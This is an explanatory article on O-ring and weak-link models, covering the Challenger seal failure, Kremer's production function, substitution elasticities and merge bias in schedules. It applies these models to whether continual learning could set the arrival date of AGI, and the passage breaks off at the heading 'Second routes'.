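# O-ring and Weak-Link Models of Technology, and Whether One Missing Capability Could Set the Date of AGI

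## Systems in which every component must work

O-ring and weak-link models describe systems in which one bad component can spoil the whole. The O-ring in the name is a rubber seal from the space shuttle Challenger. Economists use these models to explain why output can stay low even where most of the work goes well, and engineers reason similarly about machines whose parts are not all ready at once. More recently, researchers and forecasters have applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI with the full range of human mental abilities. If AGI needs every one of those abilities, one slow-developing ability could determine when it arrives.

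### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger began to break up about 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. In its June 1986 report, the presidential Rogers Commission traced the loss to one joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. Hot gas leaked through the joint and eventually breached or weakened the external fuel tank. The Commission found that no other part of the shuttle had contributed to the leak.

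Each of the two boosters consisted of four steel segments full of propellant, which crews stacked at the launch site. Where two segments met, the rim of the upper one slid into a slot in the lower one, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the circumference to keep burning gas from escaping through the gap. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. If gas got past it, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the joint the same way. Challenger's boosters had six such joints, and all six had to hold.

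The pressure meant to seat the rings also pulled the joint apart. In the first 0.6 seconds after ignition, the gap could widen by 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary. A compressed ring therefore had to spring back fast enough to follow the moving metal, and cold rubber springs back slowly. In tests, a ring at 75°F sprang back five times faster than a ring at 30°F. The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the Commission put the coldest point of the failed joint at about 28°F. It concluded that both rings were probably failing to follow the gap as it opened. Smoke appeared near the joint less than a second after ignition, and flame appeared about 58 seconds into the flight.

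A backup is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the part it backs up. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each of a joint's two rings fails on one launch in 100. If the failures are independent, both rings fail together on one launch in 10,000. If cold weather also disables both rings at once on one launch in 500, the joint fails on about one launch in 480, some twenty times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The secondary ring did not save Challenger because the cold stiffened both rings and the same movement of the metal opened the gap at both. Rainwater may also have frozen in the joint, and tests showed that ice could push the secondary ring out of its seat.

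Part of this was old news. The Rogers Commission described a 1977 test in which the joint bent open under pressure, where the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that it would close. The designers had lengthened the rim to make room for a second ring, and the longer rim bent more easily, so the backup came at some cost to the seal it was backing up. The older Titan III rocket, on which Thiokol had based its design, had only one ring per joint, and by 1984 it had flown over a thousand joints without a failure. (Its insulation fitted more tightly and kept much of the gas away from the ring.)

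In 1980 NASA classed the shuttle joint as "1R", where the R stood for redundant. It dropped the R in December 1982, after tests showed that the secondary O-ring might not seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Many managers went on treating the joint as redundant in all but the worst cases. Analyses at the time covered the geometry of the metal but not the effect of temperature on the rubber. On a flight in January 1985 with a joint temperature of 53°F, soot got past a primary ring and heat reached the secondary. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised in writing against flying below 53°F, but the Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of that advice.

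The Commission blamed a faulty design that was too sensitive to temperature, dimensions, reuse and several other factors. It found no flight hardware outside its specifications, though retellings often reduce the accident to a cheap part that broke. Whether the shuttle had a backup depends on how finely one divides it up, since each joint had two rings but none of the six joints was a spare. The same difficulty arises with minds and AI systems, whose parts are much less obvious.

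### Components, complements and substitutes

Here, a component is any part, task or capability that a larger system uses. Components are complements when improving one raises the value of another, and substitutes when one can replace another. A weak link is a component whose poor performance limits the whole system, however good the other components are.

A car's parts are complements. The car needs its engine, fuel, steering and battery, and a better engine does nothing when the tank is empty. If twelve guests each bring a dish to dinner, the dishes are substitutes, because everyone can still eat if one guest forgets. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production, named after the Challenger's O-ring seal, describes work in which tasks are complements. Collins (2013) explains in *Kremer’s O-ring theory of economic development* that nine faultless workers and one who botches the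 job half the time produce half as much as ten faultless workers.

Redundancy and workarounds are two common ways to keep a system from depending on a single component. Redundancy means having several components that can do the same job, so that one failure is not fatal, as with a spare wheel in the trunk. A workaround does a missing component's job in another way. For example, a driver with a flat battery can start the car using jumper cables and a neighbor's battery. The car's designers did not have to plan for that, and an engineer with only the parts list might not think of it. This is one reason it is hard to tell from a description of a system which components it needs.

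### AGI, weights and continual learning

Most past AI systems were narrow, such as programs that only played chess. AGI refers to general systems instead, but people have never agreed on exactly what the term covers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition included the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

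Current general-purpose systems run on neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the network's weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples until the model can recognize patterns and perform different tasks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The weights usually remain fixed after a developer releases the model, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses this to distinguish the model from the rest of the system.

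Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her firm writes dates with the day first. The chatbot can get the dates right for the rest of the conversation because the model processes her correction again before each reply. This is in-context learning, which uses information in the current input without changing the model's weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, put the largest inputs at one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. When the conversation ends, the correction is lost unless other software saves it. Many products save such information in a database of notes that the model can look up later.

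Continual learning means keeping and building on what is learned from new experience over weeks or months after deployment. A new employee does this, needing constant help in the first week and very little by the third month. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), continual learning typically requires a model's weights to change over time. Developers largely leave the weights alone because changing them to fit a new task often makes the model worse at old ones, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Safety is another reason, since a model that kept learning from its users could pick up bad behavior from malicious ones or accidentally lose some of its safety training.

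### The argument

According to the weak-link argument about AGI timing, general intelligence has many necessary components, and no amount of one makes up for the lack of another. The components improve at different speeds, so AGI arrives only when the last one is ready, however strong the rest have become. If nine of ten necessary abilities were ready in 2027 and the tenth in 2035, AGI would come in 2035, and faster progress on the other nine would not bring it forward.

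Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this when they compare a mind to a high-performance engine, "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". They think long-term memory is perhaps the most significant bottleneck in current systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also singled out continual learning in a widely read June 2025 post on what holds AI back.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, the claim that every ability is necessary. Few people would dispute that abilities improve at different speeds, and if all of them are necessary, the conclusion follows easily. But the engine is only an analogy. Engineers know which parts an engine can run without because they have built and broken many engines, and nobody has that kind of experience with general intelligence.

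### Three kinds of need

People who say that AGI "needs" continual learning may mean that a system without it would not count as AGI, that such a system could not do the work expected of AGI, or that no other technology could do that work instead. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for another. A space shuttle with a leaking joint, for example, is still a shuttle by definition, but it cannot do its work because it will not reach orbit. Whether satellite launches stop depends on what other rockets are available.

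**Need by definition.** On this view, a system without the component would not be called AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten abilities a weight of 10 percent each and reserve the name AGI for a score of 100 percent. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, which they describe as the capability to continually learn new information. A system without it can score at most 90 percent, so it is not AGI by their definition. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) similarly lists seven open problems whose solution "any plausible AGI would presuppose", including continual learning without catastrophic forgetting.

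A claim that AGI needs a certain capability by definition can be assessed by asking whether the definition captures what people care about, and experiments do not help with that. Under Gubrud's 1997 wording, the capability might well not be required, since a system might be usable wherever human intelligence is needed and yet learn in a quite unhuman way, or rely on notes. A forecast of AGI that rests on such a requirement therefore depends partly on how the term is defined, and it leaves open how much a system just short of the definition could do.

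A component is **needed in function** if the system cannot do the work without it. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning and memory, and expect a system with a significant weakness in any one to fail at "some real-world tasks that most humans can perform". That is plausible, but the argument about dates requires much more than failure at "some" tasks. They also think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will turn out not to matter for artificial systems, in which case a list of human faculties is an unreliable guide to what a machine needs. Hendrycks and colleagues go further, writing that a system with a 90 percent score and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia" and have to relearn its context in every interaction.

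Researchers can settle much of this by giving real tasks to a system that lacks the component and seeing which ones it fails. The test is fair only if the system may use every available workaround, and the two groups disagree about workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of very long inputs in place of memory a "capability contortion" that hides the weakness and creates a brittle illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would judge a system by what it accomplishes with its built-in tools included, though they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

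The second approach is better for judging need in function. If a model with good notes gets the work done, the work did not require the missing component, however inelegant the notes are. Hendrycks and colleagues make one objection that bears directly on function, that long inputs are expensive to process and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. This is a prediction about performance, and a better workaround could prove it wrong.

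**Need in the economy.** On this reading, a component is necessary if output barely rises without it, even when AI does everything else very well. The relevant evidence is how much the task AI cannot do delays other tasks, what people and firms pay for it, and how easily they can rearrange work around it. Test scores provide little evidence about any of this, and Hendrycks and colleagues state that their definition concerns human-level AI and does not predict automation. One can accept their definition and still agree with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer quotes as expecting a "transformational impact" from language models even if they never acquire continual learning.

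An AI could fall short by definition, in function or in its effect on output without falling short in all three. An AI that did every office job by relying on well-kept notes might not meet the definition of AGI, while lacking nothing in function. One that could do only nine-tenths of those jobs would lack something in function, but output could still grow a great deal if people did the remaining tenth without holding up the rest. And an AI with every human mental ability might raise output only a little for some years if the robots, factories and building permits it depended on were slow to arrive.

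## Kremer's O-ring model and degrees of dependence between components

Most components are necessary only to a degree. A restaurant loses most of its customers if the cook is bad, but only a few if the cashier is slow. Working out how much a poor component harms the whole requires a rule for calculating the quality of the whole from the quality of its parts. Economists and engineers use several such rules, and the same set of parts can be rated good under one and nearly worthless under another.

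### The production function

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considers a firm whose product takes n tasks, with one worker on each. He writes its output as

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where

- E(y) is expected output, the average over many attempts;
- k is capital, such as machines and buildings, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to it (with α = 1/3, doubling the capital raises output by about 26 percent);
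- qᵢ is the quality of the work on task i, from 0 to 1;
- n is the number of tasks, and B is the output per worker, given one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake.

Kremer defines q as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains once the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise ruins the product. It can also describe someone whose work always leaves the product at 95 percent of its value, or someone who does the task perfectly half the time and reduces the product's value by 10 percent the other half. The average is the same, so the formula gives the same result for all three workers.

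Because the q terms multiply, small losses compound. A product with 100 tasks, each at q = 0.99, keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its full value, or about 37 percent. At q = 0.999 it keeps 90 percent. In Kremer's example, the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting falls by half throughout an economy. Production drops by 75 percent, since ½ × ½ = ¼, even though everybody else works as well as before.

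Engineers had multiplied reliabilities in this way for decades. In a handbook for reliability engineers, the US Department of Defense credits the team behind Germany's wartime V-1 missile with "what was probably the first reliability model". The textbook chapter *Reliability* (2002) gives the example of a stereo with a CD player that works with probability 0.97, an amplifier at 0.99 and two speakers at 0.98 each. If the owner needs all four to work, the stereo is what engineers call a series system, and it works with probability 0.92, lower than that of any single part.

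In Kremer's model, a firm can run as many copies of the whole process as it likes. The model assumes that, within one copy, the firm cannot make up for poor work by adding people. Kremer's examples are chefs, advertising copywriters and quarterbacks, since two mediocre ones do not equal one good one. Much of what follows depends on this assumption.

### Why good workers end up together

The gain from slightly better work on task i is the derivative of output with respect to qᵢ:

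∂y/∂qᵢ = k^α × (the product of all the other q's) × n × B

This expression includes everyone else's quality. Its derivative with respect to the product of the other q's is k^α × n × B, which is always positive. This positive cross derivative means that improving one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. If one of ten tasks improves from q = 0.5 to a perfect 1 while the other nine stay at 0.5, the improvement adds about 0.1 percent of the product's full value. If the other nine are perfect, it adds 50 percent, which is 512 times as much.

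So firms with good workers in most positions will pay the most for a good worker in the last one, and in equilibrium workers of equal skill end up in the same firms. Suppose production takes two tasks and there are four workers, two with q = 0.9 and two with q = 0.5. Pairing workers of equal skill gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units of output, while two mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Equal pairs always produce more under this formula, because a² + b² exceeds 2ab whenever a and b differ. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

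The product also turns small differences in skill into large differences in output. With ten tasks, a team at q = 0.95 produces about a third less than a team at q = 0.99. Capital widens the gap, since firms put their expensive machines where mistakes are less likely to waste them. If α is 1/3, the weaker team produces 46 percent less. Kremer cites a study by Gregory Clark of cotton mills in the early twentieth century, in which one New England worker did as much as 2.3 German workers or nearly six Indian workers on the same equipment. With ten tasks, a sixfold gap requires a q only about a fifth higher. The model could therefore explain Clark's figures, though Kremer grants that each of the facts he lists could have other causes.

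Bottlenecks also reduce people's incentive to train for other occupations. When the quality of both maintenance and accounting falls by half, the return to skill in every other occupation also falls by 75 percent. The same relationship gives people a reason to learn a scarce skill, because it pays best where the other tasks are already done well. Kremer thinks markets may still fail to remove a bottleneck in public goods such as police protection, electricity and roads.

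In *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, Charles Jones (2007) objects that the model makes output gaps far too large. If workers in a rich country never fail and workers in a poor one fail half the time, five tasks produce a 32-fold gap in income, and twenty tasks produce a gap of more than a million-fold. Jones proposes raising each q to the power 1/n before multiplying. A single q of zero still reduces output to zero, but halving every q now only halves output. Kremer had allowed for versions in which failures reduce output even less, and calls the choice an empirical question that probably has different answers in different industries.

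Both are right about different cases. If q is the chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, and mistakes are independent, the plain product follows from the laws of probability. If q is a score of some kind, the exponent is a modeling decision. Either way, one has to count tasks consistently. Kremer points out that a waiter can count as one task at q = 0.97 or as three (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the money) at about 0.99 each, and both descriptions give the same answer. But if someone picks a typical q first and then divides the work into tasks, the answer depends on how finely they divide it.

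Despite the objection, two of Kremer's results still hold in Jones's version: a task with q = 0 brings output to zero, and good workers gain from good colleagues. Only the explosive growth of the gaps depends on the simple product.

### How complex a product to make

So far n has been fixed, but firms can often choose it. In Kremer's example, a manufacturer of video recorders could build a simple $150 player or an $800 machine with a timer, a remote control and automatic cutting of commercials. For Kremer, a larger n means more places where something can spoil the product, so splitting one job between a worker who puts on the bolt and another who puts on the nut does not increase n.

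Let B(n) be the output per worker when every task goes perfectly, and suppose it rises with n, but by less and less. A firm whose workers have quality q gets qⁿ × B(n) per worker (leaving capital aside). Taking the logarithm gives n log q + log B(n), and setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives Kremer's condition:

−log q = B′(n)/B(n)

For q close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to 1 − q, the expected share of the product's value lost by adding one more task. The right side is the proportional gain from that task. A firm should keep adding tasks until the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss.

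If B(n) is the square root of n, for example, the best number of tasks is about 10 for workers at q = 0.95, about 50 at 0.99 and about 500 at 0.999. A firm with 0.95 workers that attempted the 50-task product would keep only 8 percent of its full value. Complex products therefore need better components, which in Kremer's view helps explain why rich countries make aircraft while poor ones make textiles. At the best number of tasks, the firm in this example keeps about 61 percent of full value at all three levels of quality. It responds to better workers by making a more complicated product, so better components do not necessarily make the product more reliable.

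### What the formula leaves out

Kremer wrote about workers and wages, and his formula relies on several assumptions that are easy to overlook in that context. Anyone who applies the formula to machines or minds also adopts those assumptions.

The first assumption is that mistakes are independent. When tasks share causes of failure, a chain is more reliable than the formula predicts. *Product Rule*, a page in the software company PTC's reliability manual, gives the example of two equally strong items under the same load. If a load that breaks one will also break the other, the pair is as reliable as a single item, and multiplying their reliabilities gives too low a figure. For the product with 100 tasks at 0.99, the chance of a perfect result is 37 percent if mistakes are independent and 99 percent if all 100 tasks always fail together. Most real systems will fall somewhere between, but the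 formula can't be used to determine where.

The basic model also assumes that nobody checks the work. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, likewise restricts its series model to parts that nobody repairs. Inspection can greatly change the result. At q = 0.99, a product made in 100 tasks keeps 37 percent of its value. If an inspector catches and corrects nine in ten of the mistakes, each task rises to 0.999 and the product keeps 90 percent.

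Kremer also offers a version with checks between stages, in which workers discard a spoiled item instead of continuing to work on it. In Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. Suppose a product takes ten stages of one day each, and each stage succeeds nine times in ten. Without checks, one good item takes about 29 days of work on average, and with a check after every stage it takes about 19. The best workers belong at the end of such a chain, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which builds on Kremer's model, finds that the gains from automation depend on how the tasks that AI can do are arranged in the workflow, as well as on their number.

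In the model, the list of tasks is also fixed once the firm has chosen its product, but real firms find ways around a bad supplier. Kremer gives the example of McDonald's, which arranged its own beef production when it opened in Russia because it could not buy good enough beef there and the authorities did not let it import any. He adds that a firm that takes over its suppliers' work has more tasks that can go wrong.

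### Backups

The remaining assumption, that each task has exactly one worker and no understudy, is easy to relax. If a task has m independent copies, each of which works with probability q, and one working copy is enough, then all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^m. The task therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m

and a system of n such tasks works with probability [1 − (1 − q)^m]ⁿ. With 100 tasks at q = 0.99, a single backup for each task raises the chance of success from 37 percent to 99 percent. Even poor components can make a good system this way. At q = 0.9 and with no backups, a 100-task system works about once in 38,000 attempts. Two copies of each component bring it to 37 percent, and three bring it to 90.

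How much backups help depends on where they are placed. A second copy of the entire 100-task system, used if the first fails, takes as many parts as backing up each task separately but raises the chance of success only from 37 to 60 percent. Backing up one component also doesn't make the others more reliable. If the stereo in *Reliability* needs only one working speaker, the two speakers back each other up and the system's reliability rises from 0.92 to 0.96. A hundred more speakers would add almost nothing, because the CD player and amplifier together limit the system's reliability to 0.9603.

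Using several copies also requires a way to tell which one is right. Spacecraft designers sometimes run three computers and accept any answer that two of them share. If each computer is right nine times in ten, *Reliability* puts the success rate at 97.2 percent. The formula above would give 99.9 percent, but it assumes something can recognize the one correct answer when the other two are wrong. Voting doesn't help if all three computers run the same faulty program. Challenger's two O-rings had the same weakness, because the same cold stiffened both.

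Backups also reverse Kremer's result about matching. He mentions a plane with two pilots, one of whom takes over if the other fails. The flight succeeds with probability q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂. The cross derivative is negative, so a good copilot adds less when the captain is also good. With the four workers from before, two mixed crews now have 1.90 expected successes, compared with 1.74 for two matched crews. We therefore cannot tell whether improving one component makes another more or less valuable just from knowing that both contribute to the result.

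How much redundancy helps depends on whether q measures how often a worker succeeds or how good the work is. A backup helps with occasional failures: if a worker ruins one product in twenty, the backup will usually get that one right. But a chef whose every dish is worth 95 percent of the best gains nothing from a second chef who cooks the same dish equally well. Redundancy also can't supply a skill that every worker lacks, so ten people who cannot read Greek will not manage a translation between them.

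### Foolproof work

In much ordinary work, though, more workers can make up for lower skill. Garett Jones (2013), in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, divides the economy in two. Kremer's formula applies in the O-ring sector, which includes microchips and expensive clothing. In the "foolproof" sector, which includes gardening, house cleaning and basic accounting, two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. The effective workforce in that sector is the number of workers at each skill level times their skill, added up across all levels.

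A worker at q = 0.9 does 90 percent as much gardening as a perfect worker and earns 90 percent of the pay. In a two-person O-ring firm, she would work with a colleague at her own level, and the two would produce 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent as much as a perfect pair, so she is better off gardening. Some of the most skilled people garden too, and they move between the sectors until both pay them the same. Within a country, wages therefore differ about as much as skill does, while wage differences between countries can be huge.

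In Garett Jones's simulation, the best workers have a skill of 1.0 in one country and 0.7 in another, and income per head differs by a factor of 32. Output per worker within the O-ring sector differs only sixfold. The rest of the gap arises because skilled workers in the poorer country move into foolproof work, where each extra worker adds less. Jones set the length of the production chain at 3.8 tasks to get the 32-fold gap, so the simulation shows that his mechanism can produce such a gap but isn't evidence that it does so in real economies.

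The division is useful for more than explaining wages. For a general-purpose worker, human or machine, who does both kinds of job, how much a weak component matters may depend on the job. A slightly unreliable worker can cause serious losses in a chip factory but still be well worth hiring as a gardener.

### From the ordinary mean to the minimum

Gardening and chipmaking are far apart, and many cases fall between them. Charles Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, lets the strength of the dependence vary. For components with levels x₁ to xₙ, all equally important, the combined level is

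Y = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n]^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ

Economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, and statisticians call it the power mean. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If firms use σ percent less electricity relative to gas when electricity becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to gas, then σ is the elasticity between the two. As σ falls towards zero, p falls towards minus infinity, and Y falls from the ordinary mean towards the level of the worst component.

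The table shows how much this matters for ten components, nine at 90 out of 100 and one at 10. It also gives the results of doubling the weak component's level and of making the other nine perfect. The last row uses Kremer's product, with each level as a q, and gives the percentage of full value that remains.

| Rule | p | σ | Nine at 90, one at 10 | Weak one rises to 20 | Other nine rise to 100 |
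|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 1 | infinite | 82 | 83 | 91 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 50 | 67 | 53 |
| Minimum | minus infinity | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Kremer's product | – | – | 3.9 | 7.7 | 10 |

The same ten components score 82 or 10, depending only on σ. Hendrycks and colleagues use the first rule to add up their ten abilities, but their comparison of a mind to an engine fits the fourth much better.

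Under both the product and the minimum, a single bad component can spoil the whole, but under the product, improving the other components still raises output. In the last row of the table, perfecting the nine good components raises output more than doubling the bad one does, whereas under the minimum, improving those nine would have no effect. In Kremer's formula, a 1 percent improvement in any component raises output by 1 percent, whatever its starting quality. Improving the worst component helps more only when improvements are compared in points, since going from 10 to 20 doubles output, while taking one other component from 90 to 100 raises it by 11 percent.

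If each part either works completely (level 1) or fails completely (level 0), the geometric mean, the harmonic mean, the minimum and the product all equal 1 when every part works and 0 otherwise. The ordinary mean is an exception, since it would still be 81 if the tenth component in the table fell to zero. People arguing about whether a system "needs" a component often assume that the component is either wholly present or wholly absent, and in that case any σ of 1 or less gives the same result. The exact value of σ matters when a component half works, such as a memory that consists of notes.

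When σ is below 1, the weak component also puts a ceiling on the total. Suppose it stays at 10 while the other nine improve without limit, which is possible for a factory's output but not for a test score. Under the harmonic mean, the total never passes 100, or ten times the weak component. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the same point with a formula that adds up the terms without dividing by n. Their total can never exceed the weakest component, and for the ten components in the table it would be 5 instead of 50. The two versions differ by a constant factor, so they give the same percentage changes, but comparing levels across papers can easily mislead. When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and enough of the other components can make up for any shortage in one, unless that one is zero.

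### Strengthening weak links

The weak component in the table stays weak, but in an economy people notice a bottleneck and shift resources to it. Charles Jones shows how much this can help, and a simplified version of his argument follows.

Let output equal the smallest of ten supplies, so that the dependence is as strict as possible. Each supply equals the productivity of its sector, Aᵢ, times the resources the sector gets, rᵢ, and there are ten units of resources in all. Nine sectors have a productivity of 90 and the tenth has 10. If each sector gets one unit, output is 10. But nine of the sectors are then producing far more than anyone can use, so it pays to move resources to the tenth until all the supplies are equal. At that point every sector needs rᵢ = Y/Aᵢ. Adding these up and setting the sum to ten gives

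Y = 10 / (1/A₁ + 1/A₂ + … + 1/A₁₀)

which is the harmonic mean, or 50. Output is five times as high with the same technology. The price is that the weak sector absorbs half of all resources, leaving about 6 percent for each of the others.

In Jones's full model, too, the best allocation of resources yields at least the harmonic mean of the sectors' productivities, however strictly the sectors depend on one another. He reports that the effects of complementarity are often "smaller than one might have expected", because people keep finding substitutes. In poor countries, theft, bad regulation and monopolies can stop resources from reaching the weak sector, which pulls the economy's productivity back towards that of its weakest sector.

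A second mechanism in Jones's model has the opposite effect and makes problems spread. About half of what firms produce is used as an input by other firms. Poor power stations make electricity expensive, which holds back banking and construction. New dams then become harder to finance and build, which reduces the power supply further. If each loss causes another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the original loss. Capital has a similar effect, which raises the multiplier to three, so doubling productivity everywhere raises output eightfold (2³).

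Moving resources to a weak sector helps only if the sector can use them. In the formula above, if a sector's productivity is zero, output is zero however many resources that sector receives. Money and people help a lot when a transport system works badly, but much less when nobody yet knows how to do the task.

The same good can also be a complement in one use and a substitute in another. Charles Jones notes that banks and chip designers can hardly work without computers, but someone looking for entertainment can watch television or go for a bike ride instead. His model therefore uses a σ below 1 when firms use goods as inputs and a σ above 1 when people consume them.

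Jones and Tonetti apply this distinction inside production. In their model the tasks are complements, with σ below 1, but people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. The amount of task i that gets done is

Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (labor productivity × workers)

and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. A farm has always had to till the soil, and no amount of good seed makes up for leaving that out. Farmers once did it by hand, later with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Tilling stayed essential the whole time, and none of the methods did. If the weak component in the table had a second method of supply that reached 60, the minimum would jump from 10 to 60 with no improvement in the first method.

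People can easily mistake a familiar method for the component itself. "Farms need oxen" was true for centuries, but only given the alternatives available at the time. A claim that a system needs a component is much stronger if it refers to the job rather than the usual way of doing it. Even then, the claim holds only for one way of making the product.

Whole processes can also be substitutes. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast episode on Kremer's paper, the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell observe that reaching orbit once meant taking the shuttle, with its O-rings. Now there are two or three other ways, each with its own weak links, so any one weak link matters less. They expect O-ring reasoning to work best for a single worker, less well for a firm and worst for an entire economy, which has more room to reorganize. They also expect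 substitution to become easier with time. They present no data of their own, but their expectations fit the mathematics. A firm with one production line is limited in the short run by that line's worst component, while an economy with several routes to the same product can drop the route that contains the worst component.

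## When the last missing component sets the date

Kremer's formula gives output at a single moment and contains no dates. To get dates from it, let each component's quality change over time. Suppose component i is useless until some date Tᵢ and works perfectly from then on, so that its q goes from 0 to 1 on that day. The product of all the q's is 0 as long as anything is missing and becomes 1 when the last component arrives. The whole system therefore starts to work on the date

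T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

which is the latest of the components' dates. The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum give the same date.

Most real components improve gradually, so the system's arrival date depends on how good the whole has to be. Under Kremer's product, ten components at 90 percent each give only 35 percent of full value, and the whole reaches 90 percent only when each component reaches about 99 percent. The system can therefore arrive well after its last component starts to look good. Under the ordinary mean, it can arrive before the last component does, since nine perfect components and one at zero already average 90 percent. The maximum of the component dates is most accurate when each component either works or doesn't.

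### The latest of several uncertain dates

If a system needs five components and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all five will be ready by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A forecaster who is fairly confident about each component should therefore still put the odds at about two to one against the whole system being ready by 2030.

Average waits show the same effect. Suppose each of five components takes 4 years on average, and its chance of arriving in the coming month stays the same however long people have already waited (statisticians call this an exponential wait). The first arrival takes 4/5 of a year on average, since any of the five will do. With four still missing, the next takes 4/4 of a year, then 4/3, then 4/2, and the last one takes 4 years. The total is

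4 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 9.1 years

Each component has an expected wait of at most 4 years, but the expected wait for the system is more than twice that. The gap depends on how uncertain the dates are. If each component were sure to arrive between 3 and 5 years from now, with every moment in between equally likely, the last would arrive after 4.7 years on average.

Project schedulers call this merge bias, because it appears wherever parallel lines of work merge. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a project that must pass an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each test has a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36 percent. Adding a third such test lowers it to 22 percent.

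GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose builder was most worried about a milestone with 57 activities leading into it. If each activity had a 99 percent chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the milestone would have a 56 percent chance of being on time. At 95 percent each, its chance would be 5 percent. The schedule contained 3,920 unfinished activities, and a review two months earlier had identified one risk. In *Path Convergence*, GAO advises managers to check whether an activity with very many predecessors needs them all.

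PERT, a planning method from the 1950s, makes the same error. It adds up average durations along the longest chain of tasks, which amounts to picking the latest average date. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which this made a manager's very poor chances look very good. The bias is considerable when parallel paths have similar average lengths and large variances, as the five exponential waits do.

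Shared causes reduce the bias. Suppose all five components depend on the same funding, which has a 90 percent chance of being approved, and each component then succeeds independently with probability 8/9. Each is still 80 percent likely, but the chance of getting all five is 0.9 × (8/9)⁵, or 50 percent. If the funding has an 80 percent chance and is all that any component needs, the chance of getting all five rises to 80 percent. That is the maximum, because a system is never more likely to be ready than its least likely component. If the components instead compete for the same few engineers, success with one may delay another, and the joint chance can fall below the 33 percent for independent components.

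AI abilities probably share several causes, such as computing power and investment, so multiplying their separate chances of arriving by a given date will usually underestimate the chance that all of them arrive by then. The size of the error is hard to say without knowing how strongly the causes are shared.

### One slow component or several moderate ones

Two systems can have similar expected dates for different reasons. The table compares a system of five components that each take 4 years on average with a system in which one component averages 8 years and the other four average 1 year each. All waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed. The last two rows add a second way of doing a component's job, which takes as long on average as the first.

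| | Five alike | One slow, four quick |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for all five | 9.1 years | 8.3 years |
| Chance that the slow one (or any given one of the five alike) arrives last | 20% | 78% |
| Average wait if that component is ready today | 8.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Average wait if that component has a second route | 8.5 years | 4.6 years |
| Average wait if every component has a second route | 4.6 years | 4.2 years |

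If one component is slow, a forecaster can almost ignore the others, because the expected wait for the whole system is only about four months longer than for that component alone. A breakthrough on the slow component brings the date forward by six years. If there are five similar components instead, a breakthrough on any one of them brings the date forward by less than a year, and nobody can tell in advance which will come last.

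Anyone who thinks continual learning will set the date of AGI assumes that AI looks like the right-hand column. For continual learning to set the date, it must be necessary and unsolved, and the other necessary abilities must be likely to arrive well before it.

### Second routes

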